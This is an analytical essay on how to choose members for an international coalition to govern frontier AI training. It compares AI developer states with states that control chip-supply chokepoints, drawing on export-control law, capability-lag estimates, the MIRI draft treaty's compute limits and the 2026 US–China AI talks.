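# Developer home states or chip chokepoint holders as members of a frontier AI coalition

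## How frontier AI depends on a few chip suppliers

Companies train the most capable AI systems on very large numbers of specialised chips. Park (2026) points out in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that no single country makes everything those chips require. Production depends on firms in the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and at several steps only one, two or three firms in the world can do the work. A group of governments that wanted to slow, license or inspect this training could not include every state with an interest in AI, so it would have to decide which members are essential.

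A *frontier model* is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the best available at the time. A *developer state* is one where a company that trains frontier models is headquartered. The developer states are the United States and China and, to a degree, the United Kingdom and France. A *chokepoint* is a step in making AI chips that has very few suppliers and that nobody can replace within a few years. A *chokepoint state* is one whose government has legal authority over a chokepoint supplier, chiefly Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A coalition's *membership rule* determines which states it must include, which are the developer states under the developer rule and the chokepoint states under the chokepoint rule.

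People propose small coalitions because large ones move slowly. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control regime for goods with both civilian and military uses, all members, including Russia, must agree before an item is added to the control list. This can take up to three years, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, an early 2025 survey by the Washington think tank CSIS.

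### From design to training run

American companies lead in designing AI chips, the first step in making them. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market-research firm IDC, names Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, all American, as the customers behind the strong demand for advanced manufacturing. American products also lead in electronic design automation, the software engineers use to lay out circuits. Dylan, a former head of policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, writes of US "dominance" in chip design in the essay *Challenges to Chokepoints* but gives no market share. The nearest substitute for an American designer is usually another American designer. The nearest outside the United States is Huawei, which designs AI chips in China.

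The next step is to print the design on silicon. A lithography machine uses a patterned mask to project light onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The light softens parts of the coating, and the factory washes those away, etches the exposed silicon and repeats the process for the next layer. Finer circuits need shorter wavelengths. Older "immersion" machines use deep ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres and are used for chips down to the generation the industry calls 7nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light at 13.5 nanometres, for the 5nm generation and later ones.

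The Dutch firm ASML makes every EUV machine in the world, about 70 a year, but it depends on other firms to do so. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to steer the beam through a vacuum with mirrors. Only the German firm Zeiss makes these mirrors, which have hundreds of layers, each a few nanometres thick. A laser produces the light by striking droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heating them to 220,000 degrees Celsius. ASML's American subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego with lasers from Trumpf, another German firm. *ASML advierte*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, recounts that Canon and Nikon of Japan both tried to develop EUV machines and gave up. The nearest substitute is therefore an immersion machine, used several times on the same chip layer.

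Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating, comes mainly from Japan. Mizuho Bank lists five Japanese makers: Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Sumitomo Chemical, Fujifilm and Shin-Etsu Chemical. TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, puts Japan's share at over 70 percent of the world photoresist market and 95 percent of high-end EUV resist. Envisioning's *EUV Photoresist Materials*, an undated market profile, puts the EUV share at about 91 percent. Japan also makes the machines that spread the resist on the wafer and develop it after exposure. Tokyo Electron had 91 percent of that market in 2025 according to Envalith, an investor-research site, and SemiAnalysis earlier put its share of the EUV segment at 100 percent. The nearest substitutes for Japanese resist are South Korean. DigitalToday reports that Korean products serve ordinary EUV processes, but that chipmakers still struggle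 to get good results without Japanese materials on the newest "High-NA" machines, which print finer features.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does most of the fabrication. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned 75 percent of the revenue of the world's contract chipmakers, compared with 6 percent for Samsung of South Korea and 5 percent for SMIC of China, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026). TrendForce put TSMC's share at 72.5 percent in the previous quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Zeng's forecast for 2026 is lower, at 44 percent, because IDC also counts companies that make chips of their own design. All these figures include chips made with older processes as well as the most advanced ones, so none of them measures TSMC's share of AI chips.

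Samsung and Intel are the nearest substitutes for TSMC. Both had 2nm-generation chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) forecast that TSMC's first would not arrive until the third quarter. But those early chips were laptop and phone processors, which are much smaller than AI processors and easier to make without flaws.

TSMC also packages AI chips. Its CoWoS process mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a shared base so data can move between them quickly. Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its CoWoS target to 125,000 wafers a month. Intel sells a competing packaging method.

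The memory in that package is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of ordinary memory chips (DRAM) with very fast connections. Without it the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. SK hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion. The estimate is rough because Bernstein derived it from regional export statistics, but both firms are Korean, so the country's position is the same either way. Micron is the nearest substitute for the Korean suppliers. China's CXMT had 9 percent of all DRAM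 in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), but it does not appear in Counterpoint's HBM table.

The finished processors go into servers in a data centre, where an operator links thousands of them to work on one model. A training run then adjusts the model's internal numbers repeatedly for weeks or months. AI developers and the cloud companies that host them, most of them American or Chinese, carry out this last step. Once a chip is running in a data centre, it is part of the *installed stock* and can keep training models without anything further from ASML or TSMC. *New supply* means the chips, memory and chipmaking machines still to be delivered.

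### Which steps are chokepoints

A large market share alone does not make a supplier a chokepoint, since customers may be able to switch. Dylan proposes a stricter test, in which the supplier's product should have few substitutes and be hard to innovate around, and newcomers should face high barriers to entry. Dylan applies the test only to ASML, but it works for the other suppliers too.

The Netherlands has the clearest case because the Dutch firm ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. Developing the technology cost an estimated tens of billions of dollars, the light source alone has more than 450,000 components, and engineers whom ASML stations beside its customers' machines hold much of the know-how. Researchers have tried other ways to print fine circuits. Analysts most often mention nanoimprint, which stamps the pattern onto the wafer, but Canon has invested in it for years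 without finding a stamp that lasts.

China is trying to get round its lack of EUV machines in two ways. SMIC already makes 7nm chips by exposing each layer several times on immersion machines, which takes longer, spoils more chips and raises the cost of each good one. China has plenty of these machines. *Китайские чипмейкеры накопили 343 иммерсионных DUV-сканера* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports a Washington think tank's count of 343 ASML immersion machines in Chinese hands. China is also building its own EUV machine. Xataka dates the first leaks about a Huawei-led prototype to March 2025 and expects a machine before 2030. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told the Financial Times that squeezing China too hard could create a competitor, but on an earnings call in October 2026 he called the likelihood of major Chinese competition "pretty low", as quoted in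 Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026). ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 machine revenue to come from China, so Fouquet has commercial reasons for both statements.

Japan passes as well, though several firms share its position. The barrier to entry is mostly time. For each new generation of chips, a resist supplier and a chipmaker go through hundreds of rounds of testing together, according to Tom's Hardware, and a chipmaker that changed supplier would have to repeat much of that work. Korean resist is a partial substitute. A newer type of resist, based on metal oxides, is one way around today's resists, but JSR entered that field early by buying Inpria, an American start-up in next-generation EUV resist, in 2021. JSR now belongs to Japan Investment Corp., a state-backed fund. LaPedus, in *The Latest News In Lithography*, relays a Reuters report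 that the fund is considering a sale, with Fujifilm and Mitsubishi Chemical as possible buyers. A sale to either would keep JSR under Japanese ownership.

The doubt about Taiwan is whether other firms could replace TSMC. Samsung and Intel can also make 2nm chips, but they lack TSMC's volume and yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Counterpoint says Samsung still has to improve its 2nm yield before it can win advanced orders, and a newcomer without Samsung's money and decades of experience would have further to go. There is little spare capacity in the meantime, because AI demand for advanced chips and packaging exceeded supply through the third quarter of 2026 and TSMC's 3nm lines were full. A developer could try to work around TSMC by using more chips of an older generation, but this would cost more and use more electricity. On balance Taiwan passes, because other firms could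 take over part of TSMC's work but probably not most of it within a few years.

South Korea's chokepoint is the weakest when judged by available substitutes, since Micron, which is under American jurisdiction, also sells high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But Micron has less than a fifth of the HBM market, and the memory makers' main new factories will not start production until 2028, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026), a Chinese account of Counterpoint's figures. Until then, Micron could not replace the Korean firms' output. In the longer run, CXMT could also become a a substitute. Its share of the whole DRAM market rose from 4 to 10 percent in the year to mid-2026, then fell by a point. Korea's chokepoint may therefore not last as long as the Dutch one.

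### What an export licence lets a government do

The usual legal tool for using a chokepoint is the *export control*, a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or services leave the country. The list normally includes technical thresholds. Officials can weigh the buyer, the destination and the intended use before they grant or refuse a licence, and they can withdraw it later, as the Dutch government did in January 2024 for two of ASML's better immersion models.

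The effect of an export control depends heavily on its technical threshold, and also on whether officials approve or deny licences by default. The Dutch rule of June 2023 covered immersion machines that can align one circuit layer over another to within 1.5 nanometres. ASML's NXT:1980i is slightly less precise and needed no Dutch licence until September 2024. That model accounts for 270 of the 343 machines in the Chinese count. For advanced chips bound for China, American officials generally start from a presumption of denial, which makes the licence requirement close to a ban. Japan did not adopt that presumption for its own 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment.

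CSIS found that all four chokepoint states have the legal power to put advanced chips and chipmaking equipment on a national control list without waiting for agreement among Wassenaar members. The Netherlands relied on an article of the EU's export regulation that lets a member state act alone for public security. Japan used a 1949 foreign-trade law to control exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment. South Korea and Taiwan have separate laws that restrict the transfer of chip technology to China.

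However, their powers are narrower than Washington's. None of the four has a real counterpart to the American foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. As of early 2025, none had publicly barred sales to named Chinese AI and chip companies, or used its export-control law to stop its citizens from servicing advanced chip factories in China.

A government's control over a supplier also depends on where the supplier does its work. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where production takes place, and cautions that neither link alone gives a government control. For example, ASML is Dutch and owns the business that makes its light source, but the factory is in California. In 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for certain chipmaking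 chemicals bound for South Korea. Japanese firms then moved production of those chemicals to subsidiaries in South Korea, where the Japanese licence no longer applied.

Finally, a licence requirement affects only new supply, and buyers can often anticipate it. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023, but Japan did not begin enforcing them until July, and the Netherlands until September. China imported $5 billion of this equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

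## Which states are on each list and where the lists differ

The chokepoint list comes fairly directly from the test of substitutes. The developer list is harder to draw up, because a country's best model may trail the world's best by a few months or by several years. A coalition has to decide how far behind a state can be and still count as essential.

The cut-off matters because a state that stays outside can catch up. If the members stop training for a year and an outsider six months behind continues at its usual pace, its firms would reach the members' level after about six months and lead for the other six. A coalition therefore needs every state whose lag is shorter than the pause it wants to hold. In practice the outsider might need longer, since trailing developers partly learn from leading ones, for example through distillation (training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger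 one). *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) includes better defences against distillation among the conditions under which the American lead over China would grow quickly.

### The developer list at three cut-offs

The company Artificial Analysis (2026) compares models from many countries on its Intelligence Index. Version 5, launched on 27 October 2026, combines nine sets of tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The best American model at the launch was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with 58 points. The highest Chinese score in the announcement was 46, for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. France's best score was 26, for Mistral Large 4, according to Artificial Analysis' results page *Mistral*.

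These scores are for strong settings, where a model spends more computing time on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 scores only 35 at its lowest setting, which costs a tenth as much to run.

The United States is the only developer home state at the frontier itself. Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models in October, and Google had the next. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top score to 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable led only at its highest setting. Epoch AI, a research organisation with its own capability index, finds that American developers made every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025.

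Estimates of China's lag fall on both sides of a six-month cut-off. Epoch AI puts the average at seven months, with a range from four to 14, using data through December 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. That figure is not specific to China, but Chinese firms make most of the strongest open-weight models, so it is a fair guide to China's lag. Microsoft calculated a lag of 5.3 months for DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model from September 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS*. A coalition might therefore manage a three-month pause without China, but it could not manage a year-long one.

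Points convert only roughly into months. The open-weight models in Epoch AI's newer estimate were eight points behind the frontier on its index. Epoch calculates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. The measured lag was only four months, probably because the frontier rose faster than its trend in early 2026.

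The size of the gap also depends on the tests. On version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader, and on version 5 it was 12 points behind. Much of that change probably came from the new tests. Version 5 includes more scientific work, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro does badly. It scored 34 percent on a set of research tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent. More than half of the index is now based on private questions or answers, which developers cannot easily train on. Kimi still had the best score on one of the nine tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

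Other measures put China closer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded early in the year that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost closed. On Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous answers, the best Chinese model ranked 22nd in late November but was only 39 rating points behind the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Under the standard rating formula, users would prefer the Google model's answer about 56 percent of the time. Arena measures what users like, which is a poor guide to whether a model can do dangerous or difficult work, so the Artificial Analysis and Epoch figures deserve more weight here.

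This sensitivity is a problem for any written membership rule. If a treaty tied membership to one company's index, that company could change who belonged by replacing its tests. A fixed qualifying score would also go out of date quickly, since the top score rose by seven points within about a month. It would be safer to base membership on how many months a state is behind the frontier, with several evaluators estimating the lag independently.

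If the cut-off is a lag of about a year, China qualifies on nearly every estimate and France is a borderline case. An earlier French model, Mistral Medium 3, scored about 135 on Epoch's index in May 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini had passed that level in September 2024, so by a rough calculation Mistral was about eight months behind. However, the score is uncertain, and the low end of its range matches OpenAI's original GPT-4 of March 2023, which would make the lag more than two years.

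If China's 12-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index corresponds to four to seven months, the 32-point gap for France's Mistral Large 4 corresponds to 11 to 19 months. This assumes that every point takes equally long to gain, which is doubtful, but it suggests that France would barely meet a one-year cut-off, if at all.

South Korea is a similar case. In August 2026, Motif Technologies' Motif 3 scored 47 on an older version of the index, and Upstage's Solar Pro 4 scored 42. Money Today (2026) reported that these were the highest scores outside the United States and China. The leading American model scored 63, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese firm Moonshot, scored 60 on a version from about the same period, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs K-EXAONE*. South Korea was therefore much further behind than China. Microsoft's figures from November 2025 were more favorable to South Korea,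 with LG's Exaone 4.0 less than six months behind the frontier.

France and South Korea have also swapped places. Downing (2026) reports in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that by 9 October Mistral Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China, with 38 points on the version then in use. If a coalition gave its third seat to the country with the third-best model, the seat would have passed from South Korea to France in about two months.

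### Britain, France and the smaller developers

Britain's place depends on how Google DeepMind is counted. The company is based in London but belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent, and Epoch's data list its models under both countries. If a coalition also counted them as British, Britain would have scored 50 in late October for Gemini 4 Argon, higher than China's score. Soon afterwards it would have had the best model in the world, because Gemini 4 Carbon briefly took first place with 59 (Tom's Hardware, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026). If DeepMind counts only as American, Britain has no model among the leaders in any of these comparisons.

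Ownership is a better guide than location in this case. Alphabet controls DeepMind's budget and could move staff or training elsewhere if British law became too restrictive. When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, it emphasised its work with the US government on screening and testing before release. British authorities can regulate what DeepMind's staff do in London, and an order from them might delay a model while Alphabet reorganised the work, but they probably could not stop Google from training frontier models.

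France has firmer authority over its developer, Mistral, but Mistral is a weaker developer. It is a French company and trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Mistral calls Large 4 the best open model built in the West, according to Nolan's *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026). That limit to the West matters because Downing found that Large 4 trailed open models from four Chinese companies.

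France may matter more to a coalition whose main worry is hacking. IO+ reports that Mistral's Large 4 solved 93 percent of the challenges in Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and calls this a record for an open model. The article is enthusiastic about Mistral, so the claim needs independent confirmation. If the claim is correct, France would qualify sooner under a cut-off based on cyber capability than under one based on the general index.

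France is unlikely to close the general gap soon because of the difference in spending. Five American companies were on course to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The European Commission is offering up to €10 billion of public money in its tender for up to seven large AI computing sites, to be divided among several countries.

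South Korea produces more notable models than its best score suggests. Stanford HAI counted five from South Korea in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States and 30 from China. The Korean science ministry's figures, which Brookings cites, are eight for South Korea, 59 for the United States and 35 for China. Both counts put South Korea third, but a country can produce many notable models without reaching the frontier. According to Edaily, Artificial Analysis attributes South Korea's rise to domestic talent, public investment and a government project that makes developers compete for support.

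Japan could move up the list. Its Noetra project, which has 44 investors, plans a computing cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, roughly seven times as many as Mistral used for Large 4. But Noetra intends to build models for robots and factories, and these may never compete with the leading models on general ability.

Canada, Israel and the United Arab Emirates also have firms that train their own models. In a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis named the UAE among the notable contributors after the two leaders. But if France's Mistral had the best model outside the United States and China in October, then Canada, Israel and the UAE would qualify only under a looser cut-off than France. A coalition that included them would lose much of the speed that makes a small group attractive.

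### Headquarters and territory

A company may train its models outside its home state. Liu and Turobov record connections through headquarters separately from connections through production for 47 countries and territories. Of the nearly 140 products and services on their map of the AI supply chain, nine are supplied by Swiss companies and only one is made or delivered in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, but four are made or delivered in Vietnam, including the assembly and testing of chips for other companies.

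The government of the country where a developer has its headquarters can give orders to the people who decide what to train, while the government of the country where the data centre stands can send inspectors or cut off the electricity. When these are different countries, a coalition may need both governments, even if the one with the data centre has no developer of its own and would appear on neither list.

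A third connection is hardware. Brookings points out that Noetra's chips will leave it exposed to American jurisdiction even though the project is Japanese. Mistral also depends on Nvidia hardware, and on Microsoft for some of its financing and customers. So although France could tell Mistral to stop, it could not guarantee that Mistral could continue if Washington objected.

### The two lists side by side

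The United States belongs on the chokepoint list alongside the four main states because of its chip designers, design software and foreign direct product rule.

Germany partly qualifies because of Zeiss's mirrors. However, goods generally move between EU states without an export licence, so Germany would find it hard to use ordinary export controls against a customer in the Netherlands.

The table shows how each state fares under both rules. The numbers in brackets are scores on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index.

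| State | Developer list | Chokepoint list |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, at every cut-off (58) | Yes: chip design and design software |
| China | Borderline at six months, yes at a year (46) | No |
| United Kingdom | Only if Google DeepMind counts as British (50) | No |
| France | Borderline at a year (26) | No |
| South Korea | Borderline at a year | Yes: high-bandwidth memory |
| Japan | Only with a looser cut-off | Yes: photoresist and coating machines |
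| Taiwan | No | Yes: advanced fabrication and packaging |
| Netherlands | No | Yes: EUV machines |
| Germany | No | Partly: EUV mirrors |
| Canada, Israel, UAE | Only with a looser cut-off | No |

A coalition could use its members' powers to order a developer to stop, deny it new chips, or verify what it is doing. The United States is the only state clearly on both lists, so only it could both order frontier developers to stop and deny chips to others. US orders to companies can have far-reaching effects. Brookings recounts that in June 2026 an export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

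That directive concerned access to finished models, and an order to halt training might meet more resistance. It worked because Anthropic had kept control of the models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), other people have copies that no government can recall. DeepSeek and Mistral both publish weights. China and France could order them to stop training new models, but could do little about those already published.

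China is only on the developer list. Its government can give orders to Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and no other member could. A coalition without China could deny Chinese firms foreign chips and machines, but those firms would still have the stock already installed, and China is making progress on domestic substitutes. If the United States broke an agreement with China, China could not respond by withholding chips from American developers, though it could use its position in critical minerals to apply pressure.

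Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan are only on the chokepoint list, as is South Korea unless the cut-off for developer states is loose. These states could deny new supply to American and Chinese developers but could not order them to end a training run. Even if South Korea counted as a developer state, its orders would reach Motif and LG but not the developers of the leading models.

All four also depend on the United States for security. The Netherlands belongs to NATO, Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with Washington, and Taiwan relies on American weapons without a treaty. Brookings expects that if middle powers organised their own AI effort, Washington might use security relationships to discourage them from joining, or threaten to put conditions on their access to advanced chips. The four states would therefore find it much easier to deny supply to China than to the United States.

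The developer list includes the United States and China, whose rivalry makes verification harder. Neither would have much reason to trust the other's announcement that training had stopped, so they would need some way to check activity inside data centres that both treat as sensitive. As members, they would at least have the authority to open those sites to inspectors.

The chokepoint states are not strategic rivals, although they can still quarrel, as when Japan restricted chemical exports to South Korea in 2019. They could pool their suppliers' sales records to estimate how many chips and machines each country had received. ASML's engineers in customers' factories could report which machines were running. The sales records would not cover chips that Chinese firms make at home, and they could not show whether a delivered chip was being used to train a frontier model or to answer customers'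 questions. A coalition would need access to the data centre or the developer's own records to find that out.

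## The case for choosing states whose firms train frontier models

Only a government with authority over a developer or its data centres can give inspectors access to them. A company trains a frontier model with its own staff, money and machines, and its home government can inspect it, fine it, make it apply for a licence or order it to stop. The Netherlands and South Korea can do none of this to OpenAI or Moonshot.

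Governments already supervise other private industries this closely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. American meat companies may slaughter animals only when federal inspectors are on site. The United States has also imposed treaties on private firms. After it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply, and Congress amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals.

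A home government can also regulate some of what its companies do abroad. In November 2026 President Donald Trump announced penalties for American companies that try to build data centres outside the country, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he follows through, fewer American developers will train models abroad, and the US government will depend less on other governments to inspect them.

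A state can have these powers without using them. The Daily Jagran (2026), an Indian newspaper, describes American policy as mostly voluntary commitments, scrutiny after a product's release and national security measures, while China has national plans and strict rules on content and algorithms. The United States in particular would have to start acting before a model is trained.

The developer rule also needs very few governments. American and Chinese companies train nearly all the models at or near the frontier, so an agreement between those two governments would cover almost all the activity a coalition wants to govern.

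Two governments should also find it easier to agree than eight. Suppose that every member has a veto and a 90 percent chance of accepting a given change, independently of the others. Two members would agree 81 percent of the time, while eight (the four developer states and the four main chokepoint states) would agree only 43 percent of the time. However, if rivalry cut the probability to 60 percent each for the United States and China, the pair would agree 36 percent of the time, less often than eight friendly states. So adding members would slow down a US–China group, but the United States and China would not necessarily agree faster than a few allies.

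The limits must eventually apply everywhere, because a pause by the two leaders would last only until somebody else caught up. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow once the United States and China act together. The two could offer security and access to AI computing, and threaten holdouts with sanctions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with 191 parties, is an encouraging precedent, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, North Korea left, and all four have nuclear weapons. An AI agreement might attract as many members and still fail because of one or two states outside it.

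### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft treaty of November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, is the fullest version of the case for a coalition led by developer states. It would halt, possibly for decades, progress towards artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A coalition with a milder aim, such as licensing, could still use many of the treaty's mechanisms.

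An Executive Council governs the agreement, and its first members are the United States and China. They set policy and the budget, appoint a director-general and approve inspections of suspected violations, and they can adopt a new measure only if both agree. Day to day, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, checks how owners use them and updates technical definitions. Either Council member can veto its decisions. Other states join as parties and accept the same limits. The Council can invite some of them to its debates, but they have no vote unless it gives them a seat.

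The paper gives two reasons for keeping the Council small. First, no agreement can work without the United States and China, so the decision-making should reflect their weight. Second, the rules will need frequent changes as AI methods improve, and changes come faster when fewer parties have to approve them. In urgent cases, the director-general can change a training limit alone, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

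The main limits apply to the amount of computation in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. The size of a run is the total number of these steps:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

The draft sets these thresholds:

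| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues calculate how long a small group of Nvidia H100s, a type of data-centre chip, would take to reach these thresholds at half their peak speed. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The draft therefore lets people keep groups of up to 16 such chips without monitoring. At the same speed per chip, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. Inspectors would have to be at a site of that size before a forbidden run began, because they could not get there in time after seeing signs of one.

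The upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is strict even by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by the middle of that year. The draft sets the limit low because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computation. Historically, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that now takes 9×10^24. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods.

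A developer that wants to train a model between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must show the technical body its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. This rule applies in every member state, so a French company would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors to train a medium-sized model in France.

Each party also has 120 days to place every group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in declared facilities. Monitors follow new chips from the factory until they are installed in one of these facilities, and a factory that monitors cannot track must stop making AI chips. Members can normally sell chips to one another but not to non-members. Sales of chipmaking machines need the Council's approval even between members, because a state could build its own chip industry under the agreement and then withdraw.

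### The US–China talks of 2026

The nearest real case is the talks between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, who met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. According to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the first two meetings together produced agreements to improve communication about AI risks.

In September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

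In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing test methods would help prepare for an agreement, since the two governments could hardly enforce a common limit if they measured models differently. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left unclear who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert.

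Chinese and US accounts of the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November differ. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026) reported that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Its account does not mention military decisions. The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

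The military agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The public evidence for it is therefore mostly Bessent's word. Even if Xi agreed to exactly what Bessent described, the commitment concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not prevent a company from training a more capable model.

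On the day he met Xi, Trump also told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran. A day later, in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails, the two of us", but KJZZ found no details of their content or of when the two sides would negotiate them. The statements are consistent if Trump objects to rules made by many countries but would accept some made by two. That would favour a small coalition of developer states, although MIRI's draft would still be hard for him to accept because it extends the limits to the whole world.

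Beijing prefers a wider forum, at least in public. In July Xi called AI development a "symphony of international cooperation", and he has since proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. A Council on which only China and the United States had votes would be awkward to defend to the countries he was addressing.

The talks have not settled the dispute over chips either. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Under MIRI's draft, AI chip sales between members would carry a presumption of approval, so the US would have to reverse its current policy towards China.

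As of early December, Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AsiaOne expects their meeting to deal with tariff cuts and the trade truce. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* lists AI as one of the summit's three main themes, but the emphasis is on innovation.

### Rivals as rule-makers

One objection to the developer rule is that the states with the most to gain from racing would write the rules. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*, Epoch Times). Governments that think this way might agree on limits too loose to matter, or on limits that mainly hold back other countries.

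But the states that limited their weapons under past arms control treaties were often the ones racing to build them. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each had to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. A state outside the race could not have made those cuts. MIRI's draft also sets the same ceiling for American and Chinese developers as for all others.

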